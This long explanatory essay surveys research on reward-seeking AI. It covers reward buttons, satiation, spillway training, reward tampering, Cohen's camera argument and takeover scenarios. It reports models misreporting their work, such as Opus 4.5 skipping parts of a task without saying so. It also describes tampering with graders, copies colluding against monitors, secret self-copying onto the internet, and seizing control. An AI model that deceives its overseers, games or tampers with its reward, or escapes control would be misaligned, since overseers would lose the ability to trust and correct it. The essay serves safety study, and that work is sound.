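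The AI also has to believe the promise. Byrnes quotes *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on why it might not. The operator could change their mind, demand more, fail to recognise that the AI had done its part, or become incapacitated. A long delay makes all of these more likely, and it makes the press less attractive to an AI that discounts the future. At a discount of 1% a day, a press worth 10 today is worth about 0.26 a year later. An AI that wanted reward only on the current episode would have no interest in the offer unless it regarded the whole project as one episode.

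Finally, the AI must have no other way to get the button pressed. Byrnes admits that this is rather implausible for an AI that can make a billion dollars by itself, and suggests a smaller project instead, such as a successful app.

Within those limits, a reward-seeker would be flexible. An operator could switch it from making apps to working on solar cells just by changing what earns a press of the reward button, whereas an AI that loved making apps might have little interest in solar cells.

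### Work that people can't check

Byrnes considers asking the AI for a plan to align a more powerful AI, and promising to press the reward button if the result is satisfactory. The button would then have to keep the AI cooperative only until people had something better. However, it is much harder to find out whether such a plan would work than whether a bank account will pay out a billion dollars.

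But the operator would reward the AI for a convincing plan, whether or not it was correct. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, disagree strongly about what a good plan would look like, and outsiders find it very hard to tell who is right. Waiting a year would help much less than in the business example, because a flawed plan might show no problems until someone used it on an AI too powerful to correct.

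*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this gets worse as AIs improve. When people can read a record of what an AI did and judge it, they can find a fault, fix it and check again. They can't do this reliably with a system smarter than they are, because its faults may be too subtle for them to see. According to the essay, models hadn't really reached this point when it was written.

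Ryan Greenblatt found that weaker models already cause a version of the problem. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both since superseded, often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early, mostly on large tasks that were hard to check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it in its report. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

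Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause. He thinks a mixture of habits explains most of it, so it isn't evidence that these models were reliable reward-seekers. He also gives AIs harder and less checkable work than most users do. But a reliable reward-seeker would have a more consistent incentive to hide its omissions, and would admit to them only if it expected doing so to score well.

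For tasks like his own, he thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year. He was much more pessimistic about tasks where human experts often disagree and checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Alignment research includes many such tasks.

### Debate between copies

Byrnes suggests that debate might help with plans that are convincing but wrong. The operator would run two copies of the AI, ask one for a plan and the other for reasons the plan is bad, and reward whichever was more convincing. Each copy would then have an incentive to expose the other's tricks. Byrnes finds debate more interesting in this setting than he used to.

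He still expects it to fail. He thinks solving alignment and explaining the solution to a person is harder than breaking out of the set-up, for example by persuading someone to connect the AI to the internet. Both debaters want control of the reward buttons, and so would an AI judge, so all three would have a strong shared reason to cooperate against the operator.

Mallen, in his work on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, is less worried about cooperation between AIs that care only about reward on their own episode. A copy that earns reward for reporting another's misconduct gains nothing by keeping quiet. But he expects this incentive to disappear once the misconduct is too subtle for developers to recognise, because they wouldn't reward a report they couldn't confirm. Debate has the same weakness even if the copies never cooperate. A critic gets nothing for finding a real flaw that the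 judge can't follow, and could earn more reward with a false objection that sounds right.

Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers also gives some reason for caution. Having a separate copy of the AI review the work helped, but runs that cheated and exaggerated could get better reviews while achieving less. Occasionally a reviewer missed the cheating even though its instructions described exactly what to look for. This suggests that a misleading report can fool a second copy as easily as it can fool a person, although it wasn't a test of debate, in which the reviewer would earn its reward by winning the argument.

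### When no reward is on offer

Byrnes's AI keeps learning while it runs, so its operator can always offer another press of the reward button. But companies usually stop computing rewards for a language model once they release it, and it isn't obvious what a reward-seeker would do then. It might behave as if it were still in training, or act on whatever other motives it has.

Mallen describes two kinds of AI that would respond differently. A conditioning fitness-seeker always acts as if it is in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. If it seems to be in ordinary use, it works out the most plausible way it could still be in training and tries to score well in that case. A non-conditioning fitness-seeker cares about reward in proportion to how likely it thinks it is that it is in training.

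Suppose an assistant can give a flattering answer, which a grader would like, or an honest one, which would help the user. Its interest in the grader's approval has a weight of 9, and its interest in helping has a weight of 1. If p is its estimate of the chance that it is in training, the two answers are worth

$$V_{\text{flattering}} = 9p, \qquad V_{\text{honest}} = 1$$

A non-conditioning assistant gives the flattering answer whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. When it is 99% sure that a real user is asking, the flattering answer is worth only 0.09, so it answers honestly. A conditioning assistant behaves as if p were always 1, so it gives the flattering answer in both cases.

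Training may favour conditioning, because a non-conditioning AI could stop trying whenever it mistakenly thought that training was over. But in this example, if the assistant were at least 20% confident on every training task that it was in training, it would flatter the grader every time. Both kinds of AI would then score the same, so training couldn't favour either.

Developers would need to manage conditioning and non-conditioning reward-seekers differently. A conditioning one would probably work as hard for customers as it did in training, but it would also keep the bad habits that earned reward there. Telling it that nobody was grading its work wouldn't fix this. After release, a non-conditioning one might do better alignment research than a pure reward-seeker if it had some wish to help, but it would do worse if its other motives were laziness or ambition. Developers could keep it interested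 in reward by continuing to grade and train it during use, but their graders would still have to judge the alignment research.

*RL creates split personas* describes a related possibility, that training gives a model an incentive to treat even realistic situations as simulations. The model might answer sensibly when asked whether it was looking at the real internet, but might conclude that the internet was simulated when a task required doing something harmful there. Such a model could carry its training habits into real use without deciding to condition on anything.

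As the previous section described, honesty training may teach a reward-seeker only what its graders reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by some of the researchers behind the belief test on o3, points out that such a model might not behave well when it can't see a grader. The model might also learn that graders check for honesty on one sort of task but only for passing tests on another, in which case honesty training on the first would do little to make it honest on the second.

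### Giving the reward away

If an AI's wish for reward spoils work that nobody can check, developers could try satisfying that wish in advance. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen proposes that developers give the AI nearly everything it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. He compares the wish for reward to hunger. Almost anyone might steal if they had no other way to eat, but a person can be hungry and still be good when food is available.

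A reward-seeking AI is like a hungry dog, whose hunger can make it more or less helpful. Hunger makes a dog more responsive to treats, so it may work harder for its trainer, but only if it thinks obeying is the best way to get food. It is much less inclined to help if the trainer can't see what it is doing or if there is a pile of spilled food nearby. An AI doing alignment research that people can't follow is in a similar position to the dog whose trainer can't see it.

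In Mallen's main example, the AI wants developers to compute a training update using a reward of 1 but doesn't care whether they apply it to the model in use. Developers can therefore easily keep their promise to the AI by computing the update after each task without applying it. An AI that wanted influence over the model in use would be much harder to satisfy.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a real choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wanted most. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no strong preference. The AI would then value the guaranteed payment at about 99% of that outcome. Developers could add a small bonus for good work.

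Suppose an AI finds a flaw in its own alignment experiment. It can write a full report that hides the flaw, write one that discloses it, or stop early and hand in a short note. A reviewer would score these 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The AI also slightly wants to help, which adds 0.05 to the value it places on disclosing the flaw and 0.01 to the value it places on the note. It slightly dislikes effort, which subtracts 0.02 from the value of either full report. Under the satiation scheme, the AI gets a reward of 0.99 whatever it writes, plus a hundredth of the reviewer's score.

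| Choice | Value under ordinary reward | Value under satiation |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the flaw | 0.88 | 0.979 |
| Disclose the flaw | 0.63 | 1.026 |
| Stop early | 0.21 | 1.002 |

Under ordinary reward, the AI hides the flaw. Satiation shrinks the reviewer's influence a hundredfold, so the AI's wish to help outweighs it and the AI discloses the flaw. But a pure reward-seeker, with no wish to help and no dislike of effort, would still hide the flaw, because 0.999 is more than 0.996. If developers dropped the bonus, a pure reward-seeker would have no reason to prefer any of the three options. Mallen suggests dropping the bonus for work that nobody can check, but only where something like helpfulness already motivates the AI.

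The example also shows how satiation could make an AI lazy. If its dislike of effort were 0.05 instead of 0.02, disclosing the flaw would be worth 0.996 and the AI would stop early. In practice, the wish for reward might keep an AI working after its code has failed the tests ten times. Mallen says the people who commented on his proposal disagreed about this more than any other point. Some couldn't see why satiation would make an AI less useful, and others thought it almost certainly would.

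He thinks a little further training might restore the effort. But that training might also teach the AI to care more about the bonus, so that the guaranteed payment no longer satisfied it. He also argues that an AI that slacked off when satiated probably wouldn't pursue reward coherently enough to take over. That offers some reassurance about safety, but the AI would still leave the research undone.

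Satiation could also give a bad motive more influence. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for reward and 10% is a wish for long-term power, satisfying the first leaves the second to drive its behavior. It might then deliberately do poor safety research. The AI would still risk losing its reward if caught, so it would be more cautious than an AI that wanted only power. But before trying satiation, developers would need good evidence about the AI's other motives, which is harder to get than evidence that it wants reward.

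The AI may not reveal even preferences that are easy to satisfy. Mallen tried a version of the choice on Claude Opus 4.6, asking it about the Stamp Act and offering either a charity donation or a 90% chance of something it wanted that was easy to provide. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Mallen is unsure how much to believe these denials, since the model may have thought such preferences were unwelcome. An AI may also doubt that developers will keep their promise, and a conditioning reward-seeker might treat the promise itself as part of a training exercise.

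Another objection is that developers should align the AI properly, and pause if they can't. Mallen sympathises but points out that people who care about safety may not get to make that decision. He also accepts that satiation would remove natural examples of misbehaviour that researchers could study, and might tempt developers to dismiss a warning sign as a harmless quirk.

### Installing a wish that developers can satisfy

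Much reward hacking may be a reflex, and offering an AI rewards doesn't stop a reflex. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes giving the AI a desire to score well on the current task before reinforcement learning starts. A spillway is the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. The hope is that when training rewards cheating, it will strengthen this desire and leave other motives unchanged. After training, developers would tell the AI that it will get full marks whatever it does.

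This plan aims to make something close to reward one of an AI's goals, but it also needs the AI's aligned motives to survive training. The post acknowledges that the desire for a score might displace those motives, because that desire alone is enough to earn maximum reward. The AI might also come to associate its new skills with scoring, and be unable to use them fully once it stopped caring about the score.

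*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* provides some early experimental evidence. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about a fictional AI that wants a high score but loses interest once it has one. They then showed it 200 examples of that AI cheating to get its score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train it on 93 programming problems, each with a wrong test, so that only cheating earned reward. When they told the model that its score was guaranteed, it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples in its training, it cheated about 100% of the time.

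On the same problems, inoculation prompting with the best general instruction to cheat left cheating at about 50% after training, while an instruction that named the exact cheat reduced it to about 0%. The comparison is unfair to inoculation because the inoculated models had no preparatory training. The 200 examples also used the same kind of cheat as the later training, and in practice developers often couldn't predict what kind that would be.

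The result shows that a promise of full marks can change behaviour, but the researchers held back only ten problems for testing. When its score wasn't guaranteed, the model cheated even on simple tasks, which a dependable score-seeker would have had no need to do because an honest solution would have earned full marks. Every training problem was faulty, so training didn't make the model more capable, and the researchers couldn't test whether satiation made it less useful.

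### An AI that mostly wants to help

A moderately well-aligned AI might earn no more than a reward-seeker on the billion-dollar task, and it might turn down profitable plans that the investigators would have allowed. But its operator would depend less on the investigators, because the AI would have some reason to avoid even fraud that nobody could detect.

The difference is larger for alignment research. A reward-seeker describes a weakness in its plan when it expects the description to score well. An AI that wants the plan to work has a reason to point out the weakness even if the reviewer would never notice it. This AI can still be wrong, since wanting the plan to work doesn't make it good at alignment research, but people can use the doubts it reports to decide what to check.

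Moderate alignment may not be enough, though. Greenblatt says that Anthropic's system cards would lead a reader to expect Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to be very well aligned, yet he often got misleading work from them on hard tasks. Mallen's best candidate for satiation is a similar AI, one that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety research because it is also driven to score well. Rewarding it in advance might let it do the research properly, if training had already made it want to get the research right.

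## Whether a reliable reward-seeker would be safe

A reliable reward-seeker would do its job as long as that was the best way to get reward. It would become dangerous if it could get more by taking control of the reward and stopping people from taking it back.

### From wanting reward to wanting control

Suppose an AI can earn up to 1 unit of reward a day and averages 0.8 through honest work. It then discovers how to overwrite the stored reward. Doing so would get it the full 1 unit that day, but the engineers would notice overnight and switch it off. Honest work would have earned it 800 units over 1,000 days, so overwriting the reward is a bad plan on its own.

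*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that a more capable agent would also plan to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, which it would have to do to keep its reward high. If it succeeds with probability p and gets nothing when it fails, its expected reward from tampering is about 1,000p, which exceeds the reward for honest work only when p is above 0.8.

The AI has reasons to misbehave well before p reaches 0.8, because it benefits from anything that raises p, such as acquiring resources, making itself hard to shut down or hiding its intentions. The possibility of tampering later can therefore make it deceptive now. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the worst outcome, in which the AI takes over the world, neutralises everyone who could threaten its control, and gives itself the maximum reward from then on.

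Giving the AI more reward for honest work would help a little. If it got 0.99 a day, it wouldn't tamper until p, its chance of tampering successfully, passed 0.99. But the engineers would have to be sure that p was lower than that.

### Ways to interfere with the reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Following Everitt and Hutter, it sorts cases of tampering by the part of the process the agent interferes with. The coding assistant could do all of these things:

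| Kind of interference | In the coding example |
|---|---|
| Gaming a flaw in the reward function | Returning stored outputs that pass the twenty tests |
| Tampering with the feedback that trains the rating model | Deceiving the people who compare replies |
| Tampering with what the grader observes | Showing the rating model a false record of the work |
| Tampering with the code that computes the reward | Editing the test suite so that it always returns 1 |
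| Tampering with the memory that holds the reward | Replacing 1.8 with a million |

Better tests can prevent gaming, but they don't help if the AI can edit them. An agent may also be able to tamper with its reward through actions that look harmless. For example, players of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could use the ordinary controls to give itself a higher score.

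An AI that wanted Byrnes's reward button pressed would still want control of the button, even though it wouldn't care about the stored number. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes suggests that it might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, or build a robot to do it, though he can't say which. He expects it to want most or all people dead if possible, since they could destroy the button, though it might instead "domesticate" them into a species of enthusiastic button-pressers. His one consolation is that such an AI seems very unlikely to cause astronomical suffering.

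### Why a perfect reward might not help

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that tampering would be a problem even if the reward measured exactly what people want. Cohen explains their 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, but two hypotheses explain all the rewards the agent has received. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

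The agent can test what determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent learns that its reward depends only on what the camera records. Its best plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

Whether this experiment is worthwhile depends on how many steps ahead the agent plans. Suppose it assigns the two hypotheses equal probability, earns 0.8 per step by making the world better, and has to give up one step's reward to do the experiment. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.2 on every later step. With five steps in total, its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 4, or 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 it gives up. With 1,000 steps, the expected gain is about 100.

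The argument has six assumptions, and Cohen discusses cases in which some of them would fail.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A narrow task in which it never has to work out a new goal |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | A very pessimistic agent, which Cohen has designed, that avoids doing anything new |
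| It has no overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| It can experiment cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| It has some way to gain enough power to control its reward | An agent in a sealed room that cares only about reward before the door opens |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent that isn't much more capable than the people who oppose it |

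The first four assumptions explain why an agent would aim at the camera instead of the state of the world. Engineers who built a reward-seeker on purpose would already have given it that kind of aim, so the danger from a reliable one depends mainly on how far ahead it plans and whether it could gain enough power.

Turner's objection that training needn't make reward the goal also concerns the first four assumptions. Cohen replies that an AI playing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. For a chatbot, the evidence might be a user saying "perfect, that's great". He also doubts that an AI could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. His reply is less convincing for a language model whose prompt already states the task, because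 the model has less need to test theories about its reward.

The interviewers also raised Yudkowsky's example that evolution didn't make reproduction people's goal. Cohen answers that evolution learns only from real lives, and sperm banks haven't existed for long. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a policy on imagined situations, and correct the policy if it would fail to pursue reward in them.

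One proposal is to cover the camera during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen points out that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone cancels it. But each correction would make this unwanted hypothesis more complicated, so he thinks it is worth studying whether enough corrections could make the agent ignore it.

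In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain why near-certain reward wouldn't satisfy the agent. It could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. This conclusion holds only if the agent adds up reward over a very long future and cares about tiny improvements in its odds. Cohen gives the example of an agent that would act to cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. An agent that was content with a 99.9% chance of reward would have much less reason to compete with people for energy.

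Cohen doesn't expect the agent to reveal its intentions early. If it did anything that looked bad before it could win, people would switch it off, and it would lose all its future reward.

### The case that reward-seekers are relatively safe

Mallen expects reward-seekers to give more warning, mainly because he has in mind an AI that cares only about its current episode. If the AI in the first example had one-day episodes, a shutdown the next morning wouldn't affect the reward it cared about. Overwriting the number would earn it 1 and honest work 0.8, so it would overwrite the number at the first opportunity and the engineers would catch it.

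In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen gives several reasons to think that reward-seekers and their close relatives are less dangerous than schemers. Many of them want so little that people could satisfy them without giving up power. Copies of the AI don't share a goal, so they would report each other for a reward. A reward-seeker also has no obvious reason to sabotage the safety of future models, because the benefits would come long after its episode.

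A reward-seeker is also likely to be noticeable, at least at first. It has only the current episode in which to get its reward, so it can't wait years for a good opportunity as a schemer can. If a task is going badly, it may make a desperate and obvious attempt to get the reward anyway. Developers can also run the "honest tests" that Mallen describes in his earlier post for Redwood Research. They give the AI real control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, and tell it so. In theory, a reward-seeker will set its reward to the maximum even if it knows the developers won't deploy it afterwards.

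The AI may not believe the offer, since developers could easily interrupt it and train against what it did. A positive result would also show only that something was wrong with the AI, because a schemer that had to cheat to survive training could look much the same. And the misbehaviour might never be serious enough to make developers stop. Mallen points out that current models already show mild signs of it.

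### One task or a whole deployment

These advantages depend on how long the AI thinks its episode is. Suppose the AI from the first example must prepare secretly for 100 days before it can try to seize control, works normally in the meantime, and then has a 90% chance of success. It could also overwrite the stored number on the last day of its episode, when it no longer cares about a shutdown.

| Length of episode | Honest work | Overwriting the number on the last day | Seizing control after 100 days |
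|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.8 | 1 | Not possible |
| 100 days | 80 | 80.2 | Too late to gain anything |
| 1,000 days | 800 | 800.2 | 890 |

With a short episode, the AI steals a little reward and people find out, like Mallen's noticeable reward-seeker. If the episode is long, the same AI, with the same basic desire for reward, does best by behaving well for 100 days and then taking over, like Cohen's patient one.

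Mallen compares an AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment with one that treats its whole deployment as one episode. The first probably couldn't disempower humanity before its reward arrives, but the second might have time. Developers could reduce the risk by giving AIs small tasks. For example, they could ask many copies of an AI to improve small parts of the training process, each with a small budget, instead of telling one AI to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The copies would probably coordinate less well than a single AI would, much like people in a large bureaucracy.

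Developers could also lengthen the episode by accident. Companies have a commercial reason to train AIs on real use, because sloppy work causes trouble there. If they scored each action by how much it contributed to the success of the whole deployment, the AI might come to treat everything its copies did as one long task, which would give the copies a common goal.

A short time limit works only if the AI can't change it. Cohen describes an agent that cares about reward over the next hour but can break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never comes. A safe limit would have to be shorter than the time the agent needs to break the clock, which could be far less than the time it needs to take over the world.

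Short episodes might also fail to stop the copies from colluding. One ambitious copy could promise the others a high reward if they let it take control. Keeping the promise would then take almost none of its resources, so the others might well believe it. Cohen makes the same point about using other AIs as guards. A much more capable agent could offer each guard the maximum reward forever, and a guard that wanted only reward would have no reason to refuse.

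People outside the company could make similar offers. Mallen thinks a reward-seeker might even respond to rewards nobody has promised, if it expects whoever ends up in power to reward the AIs that helped them. He considers this plausible but very uncertain. Because a reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, anyone who can credibly offer it reward, including thieves and rival AIs, can control it more easily.

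### Training against the warning signs

Early warnings help only if developers respond well. If a useful AI is visibly misaligned, developers who are racing competitors can deploy it anyway, train it until the signs of misalignment disappear, or risk losing the race. Mallen worries that training away the signs could teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve honest tests. The same training could also replace the reward-seeker with an influence-seeker or a schemer, either of which would try to pass every inspection.

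Passing an inspection is weaker evidence of honesty once developers have trained the AI to pass it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 training runs produce 90 visible reward-seekers, five AIs that hide bad aims, and five honest AIs. If developers discard every AI that fails an inspection, ten remain, and five of those are hiding bad aims. If developers instead retrain the 90 until they pass, perhaps 30 become honest and 60 learn to hide what they want. All 100 then pass, but 65 are hiding bad aims.

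Byrnes expects something similar from AIs that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he says that developers know how to train away obvious lies like o3's, and that fixing problems this way will work until AIs are capable enough to hide them. He also argues that an AI seeking nearly any kind of reward would benefit from secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy would be a "friend on the outside" that could buy computing power, hire ghostwriters for a scientific paper, or blackmail staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

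Byrnes acknowledges that training doesn't always find a strategy that would work. His argument also applies to an AI that wants to write good papers, so it isn't an objection to reward-seekers in particular. For an AI that cares only about a short episode, the friend would have to produce results before the episode ended.

Developers could avoid some of this by keeping their best tests out of training. But if training keeps producing misaligned AIs, good tests will keep detecting them, and developers will still have no AI they can trust. Mallen hopes that clear evidence of misbehaviour could at least justify a pause, or slower and more expensive training methods.

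### Whether the goal would last

A harmless reward-seeker might also stop being one. Mallen thinks an intelligent AI that became convinced nobody was computing rewards any more might start reflecting on what it should want, with unpredictable results. The idea of reward may also fit badly with the much larger choices open to a powerful AI, and he asks how such an AI would view having full control of the reward process or of the stars.

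Long-term goals have an advantage in this kind of reflection. An AI that wants something to happen in ten years has a reason to make sure that it and its other copies keep wanting that outcome. Wanting a high reward immediately gives it no such reason. If an AI has both goals, the long-term one may gradually come to dominate.

A single copy might be enough to start the change. If one copy in a million developed an ambitious goal, about ten out of ten million would have one. They could try to spread the goal through memory files, shared code or messages. Mallen's example of a strange trait spreading this way is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He thinks a copy that has escaped monitoring is especially likely to turn against its developers, because it already has something to hide and can now think unobserved about what to do.

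As with satiation, a slight wish for long-term power could determine what the AI does whenever its reward isn't at stake. For example, it might sabotage safety research if nobody would find out until after the episode.

Mallen says much of this is speculation. He has some doubts about whether wanting reward on one episode would directly lead an AI to take over the world, and about whether AIs capable of that would still be reward-seekers. But if they were, he thinks they would probably try to take over, because taking control could be a more reliable way to secure even a reward that people could easily provide than depending on people during a chaotic period.

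### Bostrom's reward tokens

Byrnes also quotes a scheme from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that is meant to deter an AI from rebelling. Engineers generate secret sequences of numbers before building the AI, then design it to value receiving them. The AI can't produce these sequences by altering its own memory. The engineers hand them over at a steady rate and destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them.

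The first token gives the AI 99% of the utility it could ever have, utility being a measure of how much it values an outcome. The second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. After n tokens its utility is

$$U_n = 1 - 0.01^n$$

If every token were worth the same, the AI might risk the next one for the chance of getting millions more. Here, all the tokens after the first are together worth only 0.01.

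Bostrom supposes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, while cooperating carries less than 1%. Suppose also that an AI that loses one token gets no more. At best, a rebel has a 98% chance of total utility of 1, which is worth 0.98. If cooperating carries a 1% risk for each token, it is worth

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.990$$

The numerator is the value of the first token multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and dividing by the denominator adds in all the later tokens. The AI therefore cooperates, but only by a margin of about 0.01.

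Bostrom's worry from the billion-dollar example, that the AI won't trust people to pay, applies here too. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they will fail to deliver each token it has earned, cooperating is worth only about 0.95 and it rebels. A very capable AI may also put the risk that its rebellion fails well below 2%. He adds that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's actions are in their interest, the same difficulty that limited the usefulness of a reward-seeker. An AI that can't rule out living in a computer simulation might reason quite differently, perhaps in ways that make the scheme more workable.

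The scheme also stops working on any AI that wants something besides tokens. After two tokens, all the remaining ones are worth 0.0001 together, so a side interest worth 0.001 would outweigh them. An AI that cared only about tokens would keep cooperating, because the value of cooperating and the value of refusing shrink in proportion.

Byrnes thinks the passage is dated because nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen utility function or final goal, so engineers can't rely on the exact 99% pattern. But he thinks they could keep the basic idea by training an AI to want tokens in the same way they would train it to want button presses. They could also require several people to agree before releasing a token. He considers this only slightly better than a button on a wall.

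### Compared with a schemer or an AI with slightly wrong values

The alternative to a reward-seeker might be a schemer, or an AI that learned human values with some mistakes. The table compares typical cases.

| | Reliable reward-seeker | AI with slightly wrong values | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A high score on its current episode | Mostly what people want | Power, for some other goal |
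| Harm that nobody would detect | Does it if that raises its score | Usually avoids it | Does it if that helps its goal |
| Early warning | Likely | Possible, through honest mistakes | Unlikely |
| Other copies of itself | Would report them for a reward | Depends on what they are doing | Cooperates with them |
| A safe opportunity to take control | Probably takes it | Depends on the mistake | Takes it |

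While AIs are too weak to take control, a reward-seeker seems clearly safer than a schemer. Developers are more likely to notice it, they can use copies of it to monitor each other, and they can offer it things it wants. Mallen agrees, although he thinks a reward-seeker's poor safety research could still do great harm by giving developers false confidence. Once an AI could take control with little risk, both would have strong reasons to do it, and people would lose control in either case.

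If an AI's values are slightly wrong, the kind of mistake probably matters more than its size. An assistant that cares a little too much about tidy code is a nuisance. An AI that had a slightly mistaken idea of the best possible world and was determined to create it could be much worse. Cohen notes that even an agent correctly aiming to make the world as good as possible might seek power to make sure it succeeded. If its idea of a good world were wrong, it might use that power to stop people from correcting it.

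An AI that also valued honesty and people's right to decide for themselves would have some reason to admit its mistakes and accept correction, even if it were strong enough to refuse. A reward-seeker would have no such reason unless accepting correction brought reward.

The two goals also differ in what happens if training falls slightly short. An AI that learned most of the human values its designers intended may still care about people to some extent, whereas one that mostly learned to seek reward wants a high score and perhaps something else that nobody chose. Any concern the reward-seeker has for people would have to come from its pretraining and survive its training for reward.
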